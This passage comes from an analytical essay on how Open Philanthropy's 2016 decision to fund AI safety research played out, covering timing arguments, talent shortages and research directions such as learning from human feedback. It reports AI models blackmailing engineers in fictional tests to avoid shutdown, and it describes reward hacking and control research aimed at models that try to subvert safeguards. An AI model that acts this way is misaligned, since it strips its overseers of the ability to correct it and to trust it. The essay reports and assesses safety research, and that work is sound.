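When government commissions and courts took up medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, they turned to these people as the experts. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Muehlhauser estimated that philanthropists and other early funders had achieved all this with $10–20 million.

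The case suggests that early funding can matter even if others act later. When the government later took an interest, it used the people and ideas that earlier funders had supported, so their money influenced what it did.

The National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency, was also an early funder, so the case does not show what philanthropy achieved alone. Muehlhauser had the impression that the field would have grown much more slowly without private money, but he could not be sure. He thought the funders had been lucky that their work changed so much, and noted that people still disagree about whether the change was for the better.

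One of the failures Muehlhauser studied suggests that a government may enter a field without supporting the work philanthropists had funded. Philanthropists largely kept alive the study of molecular nanotechnology, the idea of tiny machines that could build objects atom by atom. But the American government's research programme, the National Nanotechnology Initiative, mostly excluded the field's founder, Eric Drexler, and favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. The machines may simply have been impractical, but Muehlhauser suspected that Drexler's supporters had also hurt themselves by seeking publicity before doing much technical work and by disparaging established scientists.

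In 2016, a donor could not know which of these histories AI safety would repeat. Public money might later support research that built on the early researchers' work, or it might go to ordinary software reliability and leave their main concern unaddressed. The outcome depended partly on whether mainstream AI researchers took part from the beginning, as Karnofsky wanted.

### Private power over a public question

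A donor who can ignore shareholders and voters for 20 years can also ignore good objections. In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?* (2016), published in the year of Open Philanthropy's decision, the Stanford political theorist Rob Reich described foundations as institutional oddities that amplify the voices of the rich, answer to almost nobody, can follow a donor's wishes for ever and receive generous tax subsidies. He still defended them, provided that they use their freedom for "discovery", his term for experiments in social policy whose results may take a long time to appear.

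He had explained the connection in an earlier exchange with critics, Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*. Foundations can resist political pressure because they are unaccountable. Public agencies often can't, and his example was a Senate bill to end nearly all National Science Foundation funding for political science research. But he answered "I don't know" to his own question of whether foundations actually deliver discovery.

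Emma Saunders-Hastings, another political theorist, objected that democracies should be deeply suspicious of the idea that the rich are better than other citizens at choosing experiments. She proposed public grants awarded by a jury or by lot. Reich replied that public bodies already give grants for discovery, and that her proposal would give up foundations' long time horizon and protection from politics. Larry Kramer, then president of the Hewlett Foundation, thought that public scrutiny already held foundations to account. Reich did not welcome that scrutiny, because a foundation that worries about its reputation will be less willing to fail.

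Reich's defence fits the funding of technical research on AI risk in 2016 well. The subject was unpopular, the benefits were remote, and the government had decided that AI risk should not drive policy. The defence fits less well when a donor pays for policy advice. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million of one wealthy couple's money to establish the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, because it saw strong demand in Washington for advice about AI. By Reich's standard, such influence is acceptable if officials and citizens approve of the resulting ideas. But officials who lack expertise of their own will find it hard to judge the advice.

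Dependence on a single donor can also make grantees reluctant to disagree with it. Open Philanthropy tried to prevent this by funding people with opposing views. Berger and Oehlsen describe two groups of grantees who published conflicting findings on whether language models help people carry out biological attacks. They also describe an essay contest in which Open Philanthropy gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its thinking. These examples are good evidence of open-mindedness, but they do little for accountability because the same funder chose both sides of the argument.

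By October 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was asking for independent donors to correct its blind spots. It admitted that it had been slow to respond as more capable AI systems made technical safety research more productive, and said it was catching up. It was glad that a smaller fund had paid for some of that research in the meantime. Open Philanthropy's large share of the funding made its mistakes more harmful than they would have been in a field with several independent donors.

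### Who had acted by 2026

Companies and governments eventually took on much of the work. By 2025 the three largest AI companies had about 15 times as many technical safety researchers as the leading laboratories had at the end of 2016, and Britain had its AI Security Institute. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

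The American government acted later and relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 it agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. Six companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to the December 2026 Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Some companies have also given outside evaluators access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from the non-profit evaluator METR would have access similar to employees'. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other assessors.

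The 2015 overview was therefore right that others would act once the danger was easier to see. Britain set up its institute, at first as a taskforce, seven years after Open Philanthropy's decision and a few months after the release of ChatGPT. That was soon enough for the systems that existed, but it would have been too late if transformative AI had arrived early in Karnofsky's 20-year period, a possibility nobody could rule out in 2016.

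Some of the latecomers used the early work, so it was not all redundant. Open Philanthropy had supported Cybench and LAB-Bench, tests of hacking and biology skills that evaluators now use to check AI models before release. It had supported Redwood Research's methods for controlling a model even if it tries to subvert its safeguards, a line of research the British institute has taken up. It had also funded training, including the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme, which reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security, some at AI companies and in the American government.

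In at least one case, commercial funding replaced a donor's. Open Philanthropy supported Theorem when it was a non-profit research group working on mathematical proofs that software behaves correctly. Theorem later became a start-up with commercial backing. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a joint project with Theorem (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*).

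Most of these examples come from an appeal to other donors by Coefficient Giving, which had an incentive to choose flattering ones. They show that governments and companies used the work, but not that nobody else would have produced it. A government institute could have written its own hacking test, probably a year or two later. The link to law is even weaker. Coefficient Giving did not claim credit for the EU's powers, and its appeal came out almost a year before the White House accord. Berger and Oehlsen list company safety policies and a Californian AI law among the efforts they value, but say that Open Philanthropy funded only some of the policy work on their list.

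Governments that take an interest in AI do not always fund safety. Berger and Oehlsen observe that since ChatGPT's release, governments have begun to prioritise AI competitiveness and access to chips, and well-funded opposition to many safety efforts has appeared. A donor who expects public money to replace its grants therefore has to ask whether that money will go to safety or to these other aims.

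Independent funding is hardest to replace when the findings might embarrass a company or a government. Under the new arrangements, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Both companies control what the assessors can see. Donors cannot buy this valuable access, but they can pay assessors' salaries so that they don't need the company's fees, and support researchers who work from public evidence and need nobody's permission to publish. Epoch AI, another grantee, uses public evidence to track the computing power behind new models. Coefficient Giving says companies often have little commercial reason to publish this information.

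## Judging whether work decades ahead could help

A grant is wasted if the work it funds cannot help, even if nobody else would have made the grant. For years Karnofsky had given significant weight to the argument that AI would change so much before it became transformative that earlier technical work would very probably be irrelevant. By May 2016 he had come to believe that useful work was possible, for two reasons, one about timing and one about the problems researchers could study.

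### The case for waiting

In his background post, Karnofsky quoted Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher, who said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Ng said that such AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and that he did not know how to work on the problem productively.

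The history of AI gives the objection some force. A researcher who set out in 1986 to make the AI of 2016 safe would probably have studied expert systems, which applied hand-written rules. DeepMind's Atari player learned from experience instead, so a method for checking such rules would have been of little use.

Early researchers also know less about which work will prove useful. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, called this problem "nearsightedness" in an essay on the timing of labour aimed at existential risk. He imagined someone who spends a decade on ways to make self-improving AI safer, and who may then find that AI was not the most serious risk, that she had studied the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI research would have solved the problem anyway, or that policy work mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now has less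 than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers will have better tools.

Dewey pointed out in 2017 that some safety research cannot begin until AI reaches a certain level. He also reported that some of the researchers he had met expected engineers to solve misalignment as part of making AI useful at all.

Waiting could do far more good than spending now if the danger has not arrived in the meantime and the later money does not go into a field that others already fund heavily. Under those conditions, a funder that invests $1 million at 5% a year has about $2.65 million to spend after 20 years. If each dollar of research also does ten times as much good by then, waiting achieves more than 26 times as much as spending the $1 million now.

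### Why Karnofsky thought it was worth starting

Karnofsky accepted that some forms of advanced AI might be centuries away, but he could find no systematic argument for that view, and many researchers with relevant expertise disagreed with it. In the survey he found most useful, leading researchers gave a median date of 2024 for a 10% chance of machines able to do most human professions as well as a typical person. He did not trust the survey much, because he thought most people had answered without much thought, but it was consistent with his own estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

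The objection is weaker if transformative AI arrives early, because AI has less time to change. Suppose that work done in 2016 has a 50% chance of mattering if transformative AI comes within 20 years, and a 5% chance if it comes later or never. If early arrival has a 10% chance, it contributes 5 percentage points (10% × 50%) to the overall chance that the work matters, and the other case contributes 4.5 points (90% × 5%). Early arrival therefore accounts for more than half of the overall chance, even though it is unlikely.

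All the numbers in this table are illustrative except the 10% and 1% for early arrival, which are Karnofsky's own lower bounds.

| | Chance of early arrival | Work matters if early | Work matters otherwise | Total chance it matters | Share from early arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main case | 10% | 50% | 5% | 9.5% | 53% |
| Research stays relevant for longer | 10% | 50% | 20% | 23% | 22% |
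| Early arrival is less likely | 1% | 50% | 5% | 5.5% | 9% |

A funder should care about the total chance that the work matters, not the share of it that comes from early arrival. In the second row that share falls, but the case for the work is much stronger. Early arrival sets a minimum for the total. Someone who accepts the 10% and the 50% must give work done now a 5% chance of mattering, even if they agree with Ng that it is worthless for distant AI. With Karnofsky's more cautious 1%, the minimum is only 0.5%, so the argument from timing depends heavily on a forecast that he admitted was highly debatable.

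The main case also leaves a 90.5% chance that the work never becomes relevant, about the risk Open Philanthropy had said it would accept in hits-based giving. Even relevant work might not prevent a catastrophe.

After more conversations about open technical problems, Karnofsky also concluded that a substantial amount of work was worth doing however long transformative AI took. A solution might directly reduce the risk of accidents or lead to later methods that did. Research might also clarify which properties people should want in AI systems of any period. Finally, he thought it would be difficult to build a community of researchers without such problems to work on.

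The last benefit is the hardest to refute, because a project can fail and still train the people who carry it out. But that reasoning could justify almost any research, so a funder should be wary of it. Karnofsky seems to have seen this danger, since he wrote that field building would go best if the people Open Philanthropy supported were doing "good and plausibly useful work".

A year later, Dewey said that a major test for Open Philanthropy's grants was whether the work would be useful if artificial general intelligence arrived within about 20 years. He also thought reducing AI risk looked somewhat more tractable than it had in 2016, because it had been easier than expected to find projects that both AI researchers and Open Philanthropy considered worthwhile.

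### Which work to do early

Ord explains why a funder can accept that distant risks are hard to see clearly and still start early. Work that depends on the details of a future risk is usually better done late, but some other kinds lose value with every year of delay. Setting a field's direction is one, since a field heading the wrong way wastes less effort if it is corrected soon. Training is another, because people trained earlier have longer to use what they learn. Money and political influence also stay useful, since people can apply them to whatever problem turns out to matter.

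Recruiting people has the largest potential effect, because recruits can bring in others. Ord thought that an hour spent on building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later. If a field grew by 20% a year because of the people already in it, one extra researcher in 2016 would lead to about 38 extra researchers by 2036, but only about 2.5 if transformative AI arrived after five years. Field building therefore suits long timelines best, and it works only until the field has reached most of the people who might join. Ord also warned that growing too fast could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

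Some detailed research must still begin early because each step depends on the one before. Builders cannot put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, no matter how many builders there are. Ord was least certain about this consideration because the business examples he knew involved delays of at most a couple of years.

He also acknowledged that early research on details could help indirectly. It might show whether a risk was credible, or make the subject academically respectable enough to attract mainstream researchers.

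Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason for detailed work that Ord had missed. Only people working now can do anything about a danger that arrives in ten years, while many more will have a chance to work on one that arrives in 50. If returns diminish, each person's effort therefore counts for more against the earlier danger.

He compared work aimed at human-level AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at its arrival 20 to 70 years away:

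> value of early-focused work ÷ value of later-focused work = relative probability × relative usefulness of work done now × (total work the later problem will get ÷ total work the early problem will get)

The last term follows from the same assumption of logarithmic returns that makes a grant worth more in a small field.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. Their median answers were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as useful for the early case, and that the later problem would eventually get ten times as much work. Multiplying these gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one.

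That result does not account for growth in the work on each problem. Cotton-Barratt's other model assumes that this work grows exponentially, so a 1% increase today remains a 1% increase later. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each problem, and the median answer was that the later problem had received three times as much. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so under this model work on the later problem is about one and a half times as valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

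These figures are very uncertain. Each of the three inputs to the first model had only five to eight estimates. Combining the lowest estimates gives a ratio of about 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153. Still, the models show that a low probability of early arrival is not enough to dismiss early-focused work. Cotton-Barratt's firmest conclusion was that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude.

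He also pointed out a bias against working on the early case. If someone correctly gives early arrival a 1% chance and works on it anyway, their work will later look like a waste in most of the other 99% of cases. People dislike looking foolish, so too few may choose to do this work.

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* applied similar reasoning to money, using a model that starts in 2022. A funder in the model can pay for research, pay for influence over AI developers, or save. Savings earn interest, but research can lose relevance as methods change. If safety is hard, the recommended spending is about 35% of available capital each year when the median date for artificial general intelligence is 2030, and about 5% when it is 2050. The inputs are guesses, and the recommended schedules usually did only 5% to 15% better than spending just the growth on the funder's capital.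 But the model supports the general point that funders should spend faster if they expect AI sooner.

Open Philanthropy's strategy combined the two approaches. Paying professors and students builds a field that can adapt, which Ord recommended for the early years. Dewey thought it was also among the best ways to prepare for advanced AI arriving early, because doctoral students already had many of the skills they needed.

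### The research list of 2016

Karnofsky's post listed the technical problems that Open Philanthropy had come across. Several concerned the objectives of AI systems. In value learning, a system works out what people want instead of following a programmer's formula. One method is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. Other projects would stop a system from having unreasonably far-reaching effects on the world, or from tampering with its own reward, as in Karnofsky's example of the altered sensor.

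The list also included transparency, formal verification, and making systems robust when conditions change, or at least able to detect the change. Amodei and Steinhardt had suggested several of these subjects for the 2015 overview. Their list also included calibration, a system's ability to tell its reliable predictions from its doubtful ones.

On 24 June, Karnofsky added a link to a fuller account published that week, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). The paper describes five research problems, using the example of an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

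| Problem | What the cleaning robot might do | Source of the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is faster | Wrong objective |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it sees no mess | Wrong objective |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone because nobody has time to check each decision | Right objective, but too costly to check often |
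| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket | Learning process |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory cleaners in an office | Learning process |

Many AI researchers did not want to discuss distant dangers. Ariel Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, an interview about *Concrete Problems*, recalled that researchers at that summer's White House events had often insisted on discussing only short-term issues. *Concrete Problems* avoided that dispute by presenting accidents as practical faults in existing methods, which would matter more as systems became more capable and independent. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative", and that real machine learning research had to be the starting point.

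It also proposed experiments that a graduate student could run. To study side effects, researchers could place vases at random in a simple simulated world, reward a program only for moving a block, and see whether it learned to avoid the vases. To study oversight, they could show a program its reward in only 10% of its attempts and measure how much more slowly it learned.

The side-effects problem shows why the work was still difficult. An obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, but a robot that tries to keep everything as it was will also resist changes that other people make. Measuring changes against what would have happened if the robot had done nothing solves that problem but creates another, because a robot carrying a heavy box cannot safely stop and do nothing. Amodei and colleagues discussed several alternatives without claiming that any worked.

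The paper answered Ng's complaint that he did not know how to work on the subject, but it was weaker evidence that outsiders agreed with Karnofsky, because three of its six authors, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, were his closest technical advisers. Another author, Paul Christiano, had received support for his work from the Future of Life Institute's grant programme, which Open Philanthropy had co-funded. The acknowledgements also thank Karnofsky, Dewey and Beckstead. The experiments were a better test because anyone could try them.

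The choice of problems also drew criticism. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared three of the five with real failures and found that the technical descriptions missed important causes. In 2018, for example, an Uber test car killed a woman in Arizona. Uber was training its system on public roads, an example of unsafe exploration, and the car's software did not identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. But federal investigators attributed the crash to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's managers could review its test drivers' behavior but rarely did.

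Similarly, a driver died in a Tesla in 2016 when its software failed to distinguish a white lorry from the sky. He could have overridden the system, but he had come to rely on it too much to react in time. Even a perfect method for interrupting a machine doesn't help if the person in charge has stopped paying attention. These cases show that a funder who paid only for technical research, however useful, would have left out part of the accident problem, including the part most within a company's control.

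### Learning from human feedback

The clearest success among the 2016 research directions began with the oversight problem. *Concrete Problems* had suggested training a model to predict the reward a person would give, so that a system could learn from a small number of human judgements, and had proposed Atari games as an early test. A year later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran experiments of this kind at OpenAI and DeepMind (*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, 2017).

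Their method repeats three steps. A program acts in a game or a simulated robot body. A person then watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network learns to give scores that agree with the person's choices, and the program trains to earn high scores from that network. The scores are related to the choices by this rule:

> chance that the person prefers clip A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

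For example, if the network gives clip A a score of 2 and clip B a score of 1, it predicts a 73% chance that the person will choose A. If the person chooses B, training adjusts the scores to raise the predicted chance of B.

People had to judge less than 1% of the program's behaviour. The program learned most of the games and robot tasks from between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback from non-experts, without ever seeing the true score. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which people can easily recognise but would struggle to define in a formula. Christiano and colleagues cited *Concrete Problems* as one of the works that had raised the concern behind their research, and Dewey called the result a very promising direction.

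Five years later, OpenAI used the method on a large language model, a kind of system that the 2017 experiments had not covered. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started with GPT-3, which often failed to do what users asked because it had learned to predict text from the internet, not to help people. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's own answers. The researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings, then trained the language model to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

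The result, InstructGPT, was a large improvement over GPT-3. People preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers about 85% of the time. On tasks that required it to stick to a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The method did not reduce bias significantly, and the model still made simple mistakes. OpenAI's customers were already using earlier versions. Feedback of this kind has since become a standard part of training language models.

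The history partly supports the objection that AI would change too much for early work to help. Amodei and colleagues had expected problems with agents that act in an environment, whereas the most important systems of 2022 had learned from text. But the feedback method still worked, because it requires only behaviour that people can compare and a way to train the system on a score. Early technical work seems more likely to last when it makes few assumptions about what AI systems will do or how they will do it.

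Some of the same researchers also continued the work. Christiano and John Schulman co-wrote both *Concrete Problems* and the InstructGPT paper, and Jan Leike worked on the 2017 and 2022 projects. Karnofsky hoped a community would provide this benefit, although these researchers were already in the field when he wrote.

It is harder to say how much credit a funder deserves. Other researchers had been using human comparisons to train machines since at least 2011, and companies had an obvious commercial reason to make their models follow instructions. Dewey said that Open Philanthropy had no direct role in the 2017 collaboration. The case therefore shows that research in 2016 could produce something that mattered later, but it doesn't show that the research needed philanthropic money.

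The method also solved only part of the oversight problem. It teaches a model to produce what its raters prefer, and Ouyang and colleagues noted that these were the preferences of a particular group of people, mostly their contractors and researchers. Raters cannot reward a correct answer if they can't tell that it is correct. A model can also find answers that score well without being good, which is a new form of reward hacking.

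Researchers are still studying that problem. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites *Concrete Problems* and revisits a set of small test worlds that DeepMind researchers built in 2017. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) considers the mechanisms of reward hacking in today's models. The problem chosen in 2016 is therefore still relevant, but ten years of work have not removed it.

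### The mathematical agenda

MIRI's work used more mathematics, formal logic and philosophy than most machine learning research. Its researchers asked how an ideal reasoner should behave, however it was built. Andrew Critch, for example, proved that under certain conditions, programs with limited computing power that can read each other's code will cooperate, even when each would gain by cheating.

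By Ord's reasoning, MIRI's theoretical work looked like a sensible choice for early research. A theorem about ideal reasoners stays true when engineers replace one kind of AI with another, so the work should have been less vulnerable to nearsightedness than experiments on the systems of 2016. But Amodei and colleagues had already observed that MIRI's work was more philosophical than their own and had not focused much on modern machine learning.

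The theorems about ideal reasoners never became part of how companies train language models. InstructGPT came from experiments with games, robots and text. In January 2024, MIRI announced in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, which it considered very unlikely to succeed in time.

MIRI was the largest item in Farquhar's estimate of the field's spending in 2016. Some of its ideas lasted better than its mathematics. *Concrete Problems* credited MIRI with studying wireheading, in which a system takes control of its own reward, and researchers have since looked for that behaviour in language models. The difference between how the ideas and the mathematics fared suggests that early work must be usable on the systems that arrive, as well as independent of technical details. A funder could have tested this sooner by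 asking what result would let an engineer build something differently, and when to expect it.

Other items on Karnofsky's list had mixed results. Transparency, which *Concrete Problems* mentioned only as a related subject, became a speciality called interpretability, and Anthropic has a team devoted to it. Verification had already worked for an aircraft collision avoidance system by 2016, but Amodei and colleagues warned that it was often not feasible for modern machine learning. The proofs that Claude wrote in 2026 apply to ordinary software, so they do not show that a neural network will pursue the right goal.

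### How far alignment training carries over

A method that works on familiar examples is of limited use in preventing catastrophe if the most dangerous situations are new. This problem appeared on the 2016 list as distributional shift. Early results with human feedback were encouraging. InstructGPT could follow instructions about computer code, and sometimes instructions in other languages, though the human feedback used to train it included very few examples of either. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned a general idea of following instructions.

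More worryingly, when researchers put later AI models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used this behaviour to study how well safety training generalises. Training older Claude models directly on cases like the test improved their behaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked much better, and cut its misbehaviour on one such test to about zero.

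Training on material that didn't resemble the test helped too. *Teaching Claude Why* reports that documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude, combined with stories about well-behaved AI, cut the misbehaviour to less than a third. But it warns that standard human-feedback data may not keep generalising as well as it has, because companies now train their models on a rapidly growing range of tasks.

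Anthropic researchers also found that models trained on identical examples of good behaviour can adopt different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models documents discussing a specification of how they should behave, and then trained them on the examples. The values a model adopted could depend on which specification the documents described. Good behaviour on the examples therefore does not show which values a model will apply elsewhere.

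These results support the choice of research problem in 2016 more than they support any solution from that time. Researchers can now test whether good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar ethical dilemmas, and can sometimes improve it. In 2016 they could study distributional shift in simpler systems, such as speech recognisers that were usually overconfident when they mistranscribed noisy recordings, but those systems made no ethical choices. The change also supports Ord's view that detailed work becomes easier later.

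## Finding out whether people or money were scarce

In 2016 it was unclear whether AI safety research lacked money or able people. Open Philanthropy could address a shortage of money by giving more to existing groups, but a shortage of people would require funding training and recruitment, which would take years to produce results.

### Three shortages that are easy to confuse

A field may have too few skilled researchers, and a funder may have too little staff time or too few grants ready to make. Karnofsky claimed the last two in May 2016, writing that senior staff time was scarcer than money at Open Philanthropy and that he saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones his staff could investigate and recommend without much work.

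He came close to saying that researchers were also scarce. He wanted more people with strong technical backgrounds to think about the risks and planned to pay for fellowships to train them. But he blamed the field's weak incentives for the small amount of safety work, and he did not say that money wouldn't attract more people.

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours wrote in a November 2015 essay, *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*, that he knew of several major funders, including billionaires, who wanted to pay safety researchers but did not think there were enough good ones. The Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had recently raised large academic grants, and he thought they might be unable to fill all the posts.

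A funder can train researchers if the field lacks them, and hire grantmakers if its own staff are overworked. The number of grants it finds ready to fund depends partly on its staff, because people who already know a field can assess proposals faster. A foundation with machine learning experts on staff might have found more such grants in 2016 than Open Philanthropy did. Karnofsky's two claims therefore overlap, and neither shows that the field was short of researchers.

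### What a talent constraint is

Todd calls a cause constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would achieve much more than adding money equal to the worker's salary. Suppose a laboratory pays its researchers $100,000 a year. One more good researcher would write two useful papers a year, while an extra $100,000 for equipment and assistants would lead to half a paper. The researcher would achieve four times as much as the money, so the laboratory is constrained by research talent.

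Todd doubted that offering salaries above $100,000 would help AI safety much, because the skills took many years to learn and few people were interested in the research. In a later article, 80,000 Hours added that a pay rise for one person is expensive if fairness requires the same rise for everyone. If a laboratory with ten researchers on $100,000 each has to offer 10% more to attract an eleventh, and raises the others' pay to match, its wage bill goes from $1 million to $1.21 million, so the new researcher costs it $210,000.

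In the example, $210,000 is still a good price for someone worth $400,000, so the fairness argument shows only that higher pay is an expensive remedy. The time needed for training is a stronger objection, because a new researcher who started in 2016 would not have five years' experience until 2021, whatever the salary. But a funder can also pay established machine learning researchers to change subject, which was one purpose of the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round.

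Todd thought some causes were short of money rather than people. The head of a charity evaluator had told him that campaigns against factory farming had plenty of keen volunteers but too little money to employ them. Todd thought AI safety was in the opposite position, and the 2015 round was part of his evidence.

### The 2015 grant round as a test

Todd pointed out that after Musk gave $10 million, Open Philanthropy added only about $1 million because it judged that this would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. If 300 teams ask for nearly $100 million and a willing funder adds only about $1 million, good proposals would seem scarcer than money.

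But the same round can also be presented as evidence of a shortage of money. Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that the institute had chosen 37 teams and planned to give them about $7 million over three years. About one applicant in eight got a grant, and the awards totaled 7% of the money requested. Open Philanthropy decided to contribute because Musk's $6 million for the round would have left a number of promising proposals unfunded.

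The right reading depends on how good a proposal has to be. Open Philanthropy reviewed the 37 projects again two years later, in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute*. Dewey thought four of them were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have been interested in funding them itself. The table shows how the total cost changes with the standard. Its last row is an estimate based on the average award of about $190,000.

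| Standard | Projects that meet it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a grant | about 300 | nearly $100m |
| Won a grant after the top-up | 37 | about $7m |
| Above the panel's line before the top-up | about 29 | about $6m |
| Singled out by Dewey in 2017 | 13 | about $2.5m |

Whether people or money seemed scarce depended on the funder's standard. A funder with Dewey's standard would have had money left over from Musk's $6 million and too few good researchers to spend it on, while one willing to back a third of the applicants would have needed around $33 million and run short of money. Dewey had little confidence in his list because he had not studied the projects in depth. The list also leaves out eight projects, whatever their quality, because he thought they might well have happened anyway.

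The projects closest to the funding cutoff are the best evidence of where it should have been. About eight of the 37 were below it when Open Philanthropy decided to add money. After a year, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. The sample is small, the reports cover only the first year, and Open Philanthropy was assessing its own grant. Still, the reports show no sharp drop in quality just below the cutoff, so somewhat more money would probably have funded somewhat more good work.

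Which proposals passed also depended on who reviewed them. Amodei sat on the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round, 10 of which advanced. Open Philanthropy believed that none of the 10 would have advanced without him, yet four of them eventually won grants. Because the reviewers disagreed this much, their decisions could not measure the supply of good researchers very precisely.

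The round may also have given a poor picture of that supply. The organisers told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Many of the winning projects averaged only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy would expect a single graduate student to cost. Grace (2015) reports in *New funding for AI Impacts* that AI Impacts received $49,310, which, with a smaller grant from the Future of Humanity Institute, paid for one part-time researcher for a little over a year and a few extras.

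Such small sums may have kept good people away, since a professor has little reason to complete a long application for a grant that won't pay for a student. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the two stages, and Open Philanthropy suspected that budget pressure was one reason. It thought this might also explain why the winning projects included relatively little on deep learning, then among the most active areas of AI research. This weakens Todd's argument, because some of the missing talent may have been available at the normal price of academic research.

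Other evidence from the round supports him. When Open Philanthropy read the first-stage proposals, it found significantly fewer very strong ones than the institute's poll of reviewers had implied. By 2017 it was also more worried about applicants who describe their existing work as safety research to get a grant. Any offer of money will attract some such applicants, so the number of applications is a poor measure of how many researchers want to work on a problem.

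Part of the shortage came from the terms of Musk's gift, which required the institute to spend $2 million a year for three years. If it funded a one-year project in the first year, it would have no use for an equal share of the money in each of the next two years. Open Philanthropy's contribution solved this problem. Howie Lempel, the programme officer who handled the grant, helped to redesign the budgets of about ten projects. Without his help, the projects would probably have lost some of their value.

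Lempel spent many hours on the round, even though another organisation had found the applicants and run the competition. He concluded that Open Philanthropy's part in it had been worth the $1,186,000, but he was less confident that it had been worth his time. This is good evidence for Karnofsky's claim about staff time.

### Groups that could have used more money

After several months of conversations, Karnofsky wrote that some of the organisations working on AI risk had "substantial room for more funding". This is consistent with his shortage of staff time, since a group may be able to make good use of a grant before a funder has had time to assess it.

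In autumn 2016 MIRI, a specialist group, fell $160,000 short of the first goal of its fundraiser, according to a newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's website. MIRI said it was well placed to hire more research staff and try out several candidates, but only if it felt confident about its funding for the next few years.

The gap was about 9% of what Farquhar estimated MIRI spent that year. MIRI had people it wanted to try out but was unsure it could pay them, so it was short of money in the ordinary sense. Donors may have held back because they doubted the value of its mathematical research, in which case the question is again about quality. MIRI was the largest item in Farquhar's count of the field, so a general statement that AI safety had money but no people could mislead a donor.

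MIRI's condition also concerned how long funding would last. A one-off gift can close a $160,000 gap, but a careful employer will not hire a researcher for the long term on the basis of one year's good funding. A promise of support for several years might therefore have created more jobs than a larger single grant.

### Putting a price on an employee

Todd suggested measuring a shortage by asking leaders in a field how much funding they would trade for a good recruit. 80,000 Hours had already asked four professors of biomedical research this question. The lowest answer was about £100,000 a year for an especially good researcher, and two professors gave figures in the millions.

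80,000 Hours then surveyed organisations connected with effective altruism. In August 2016 it asked 16 of them about their hiring needs, and ten were looking for generalist researchers (*What skills are effective altruist organisations missing*, 2017). A year later it asked leaders to put a price on people they had already hired. *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) reported the results and covered 38 people, most of them from 17 organisations.

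Leaders estimated how much money would have made up for a typical recent employee being unavailable, to them or to anyone else, for another three years. The median answer was $1 million for a senior employee and $250,000 for a junior one. When 80,000 Hours asked 37 people nearly the same question the next year, the medians were $3 million and $450,000 (*What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism*, 2018).

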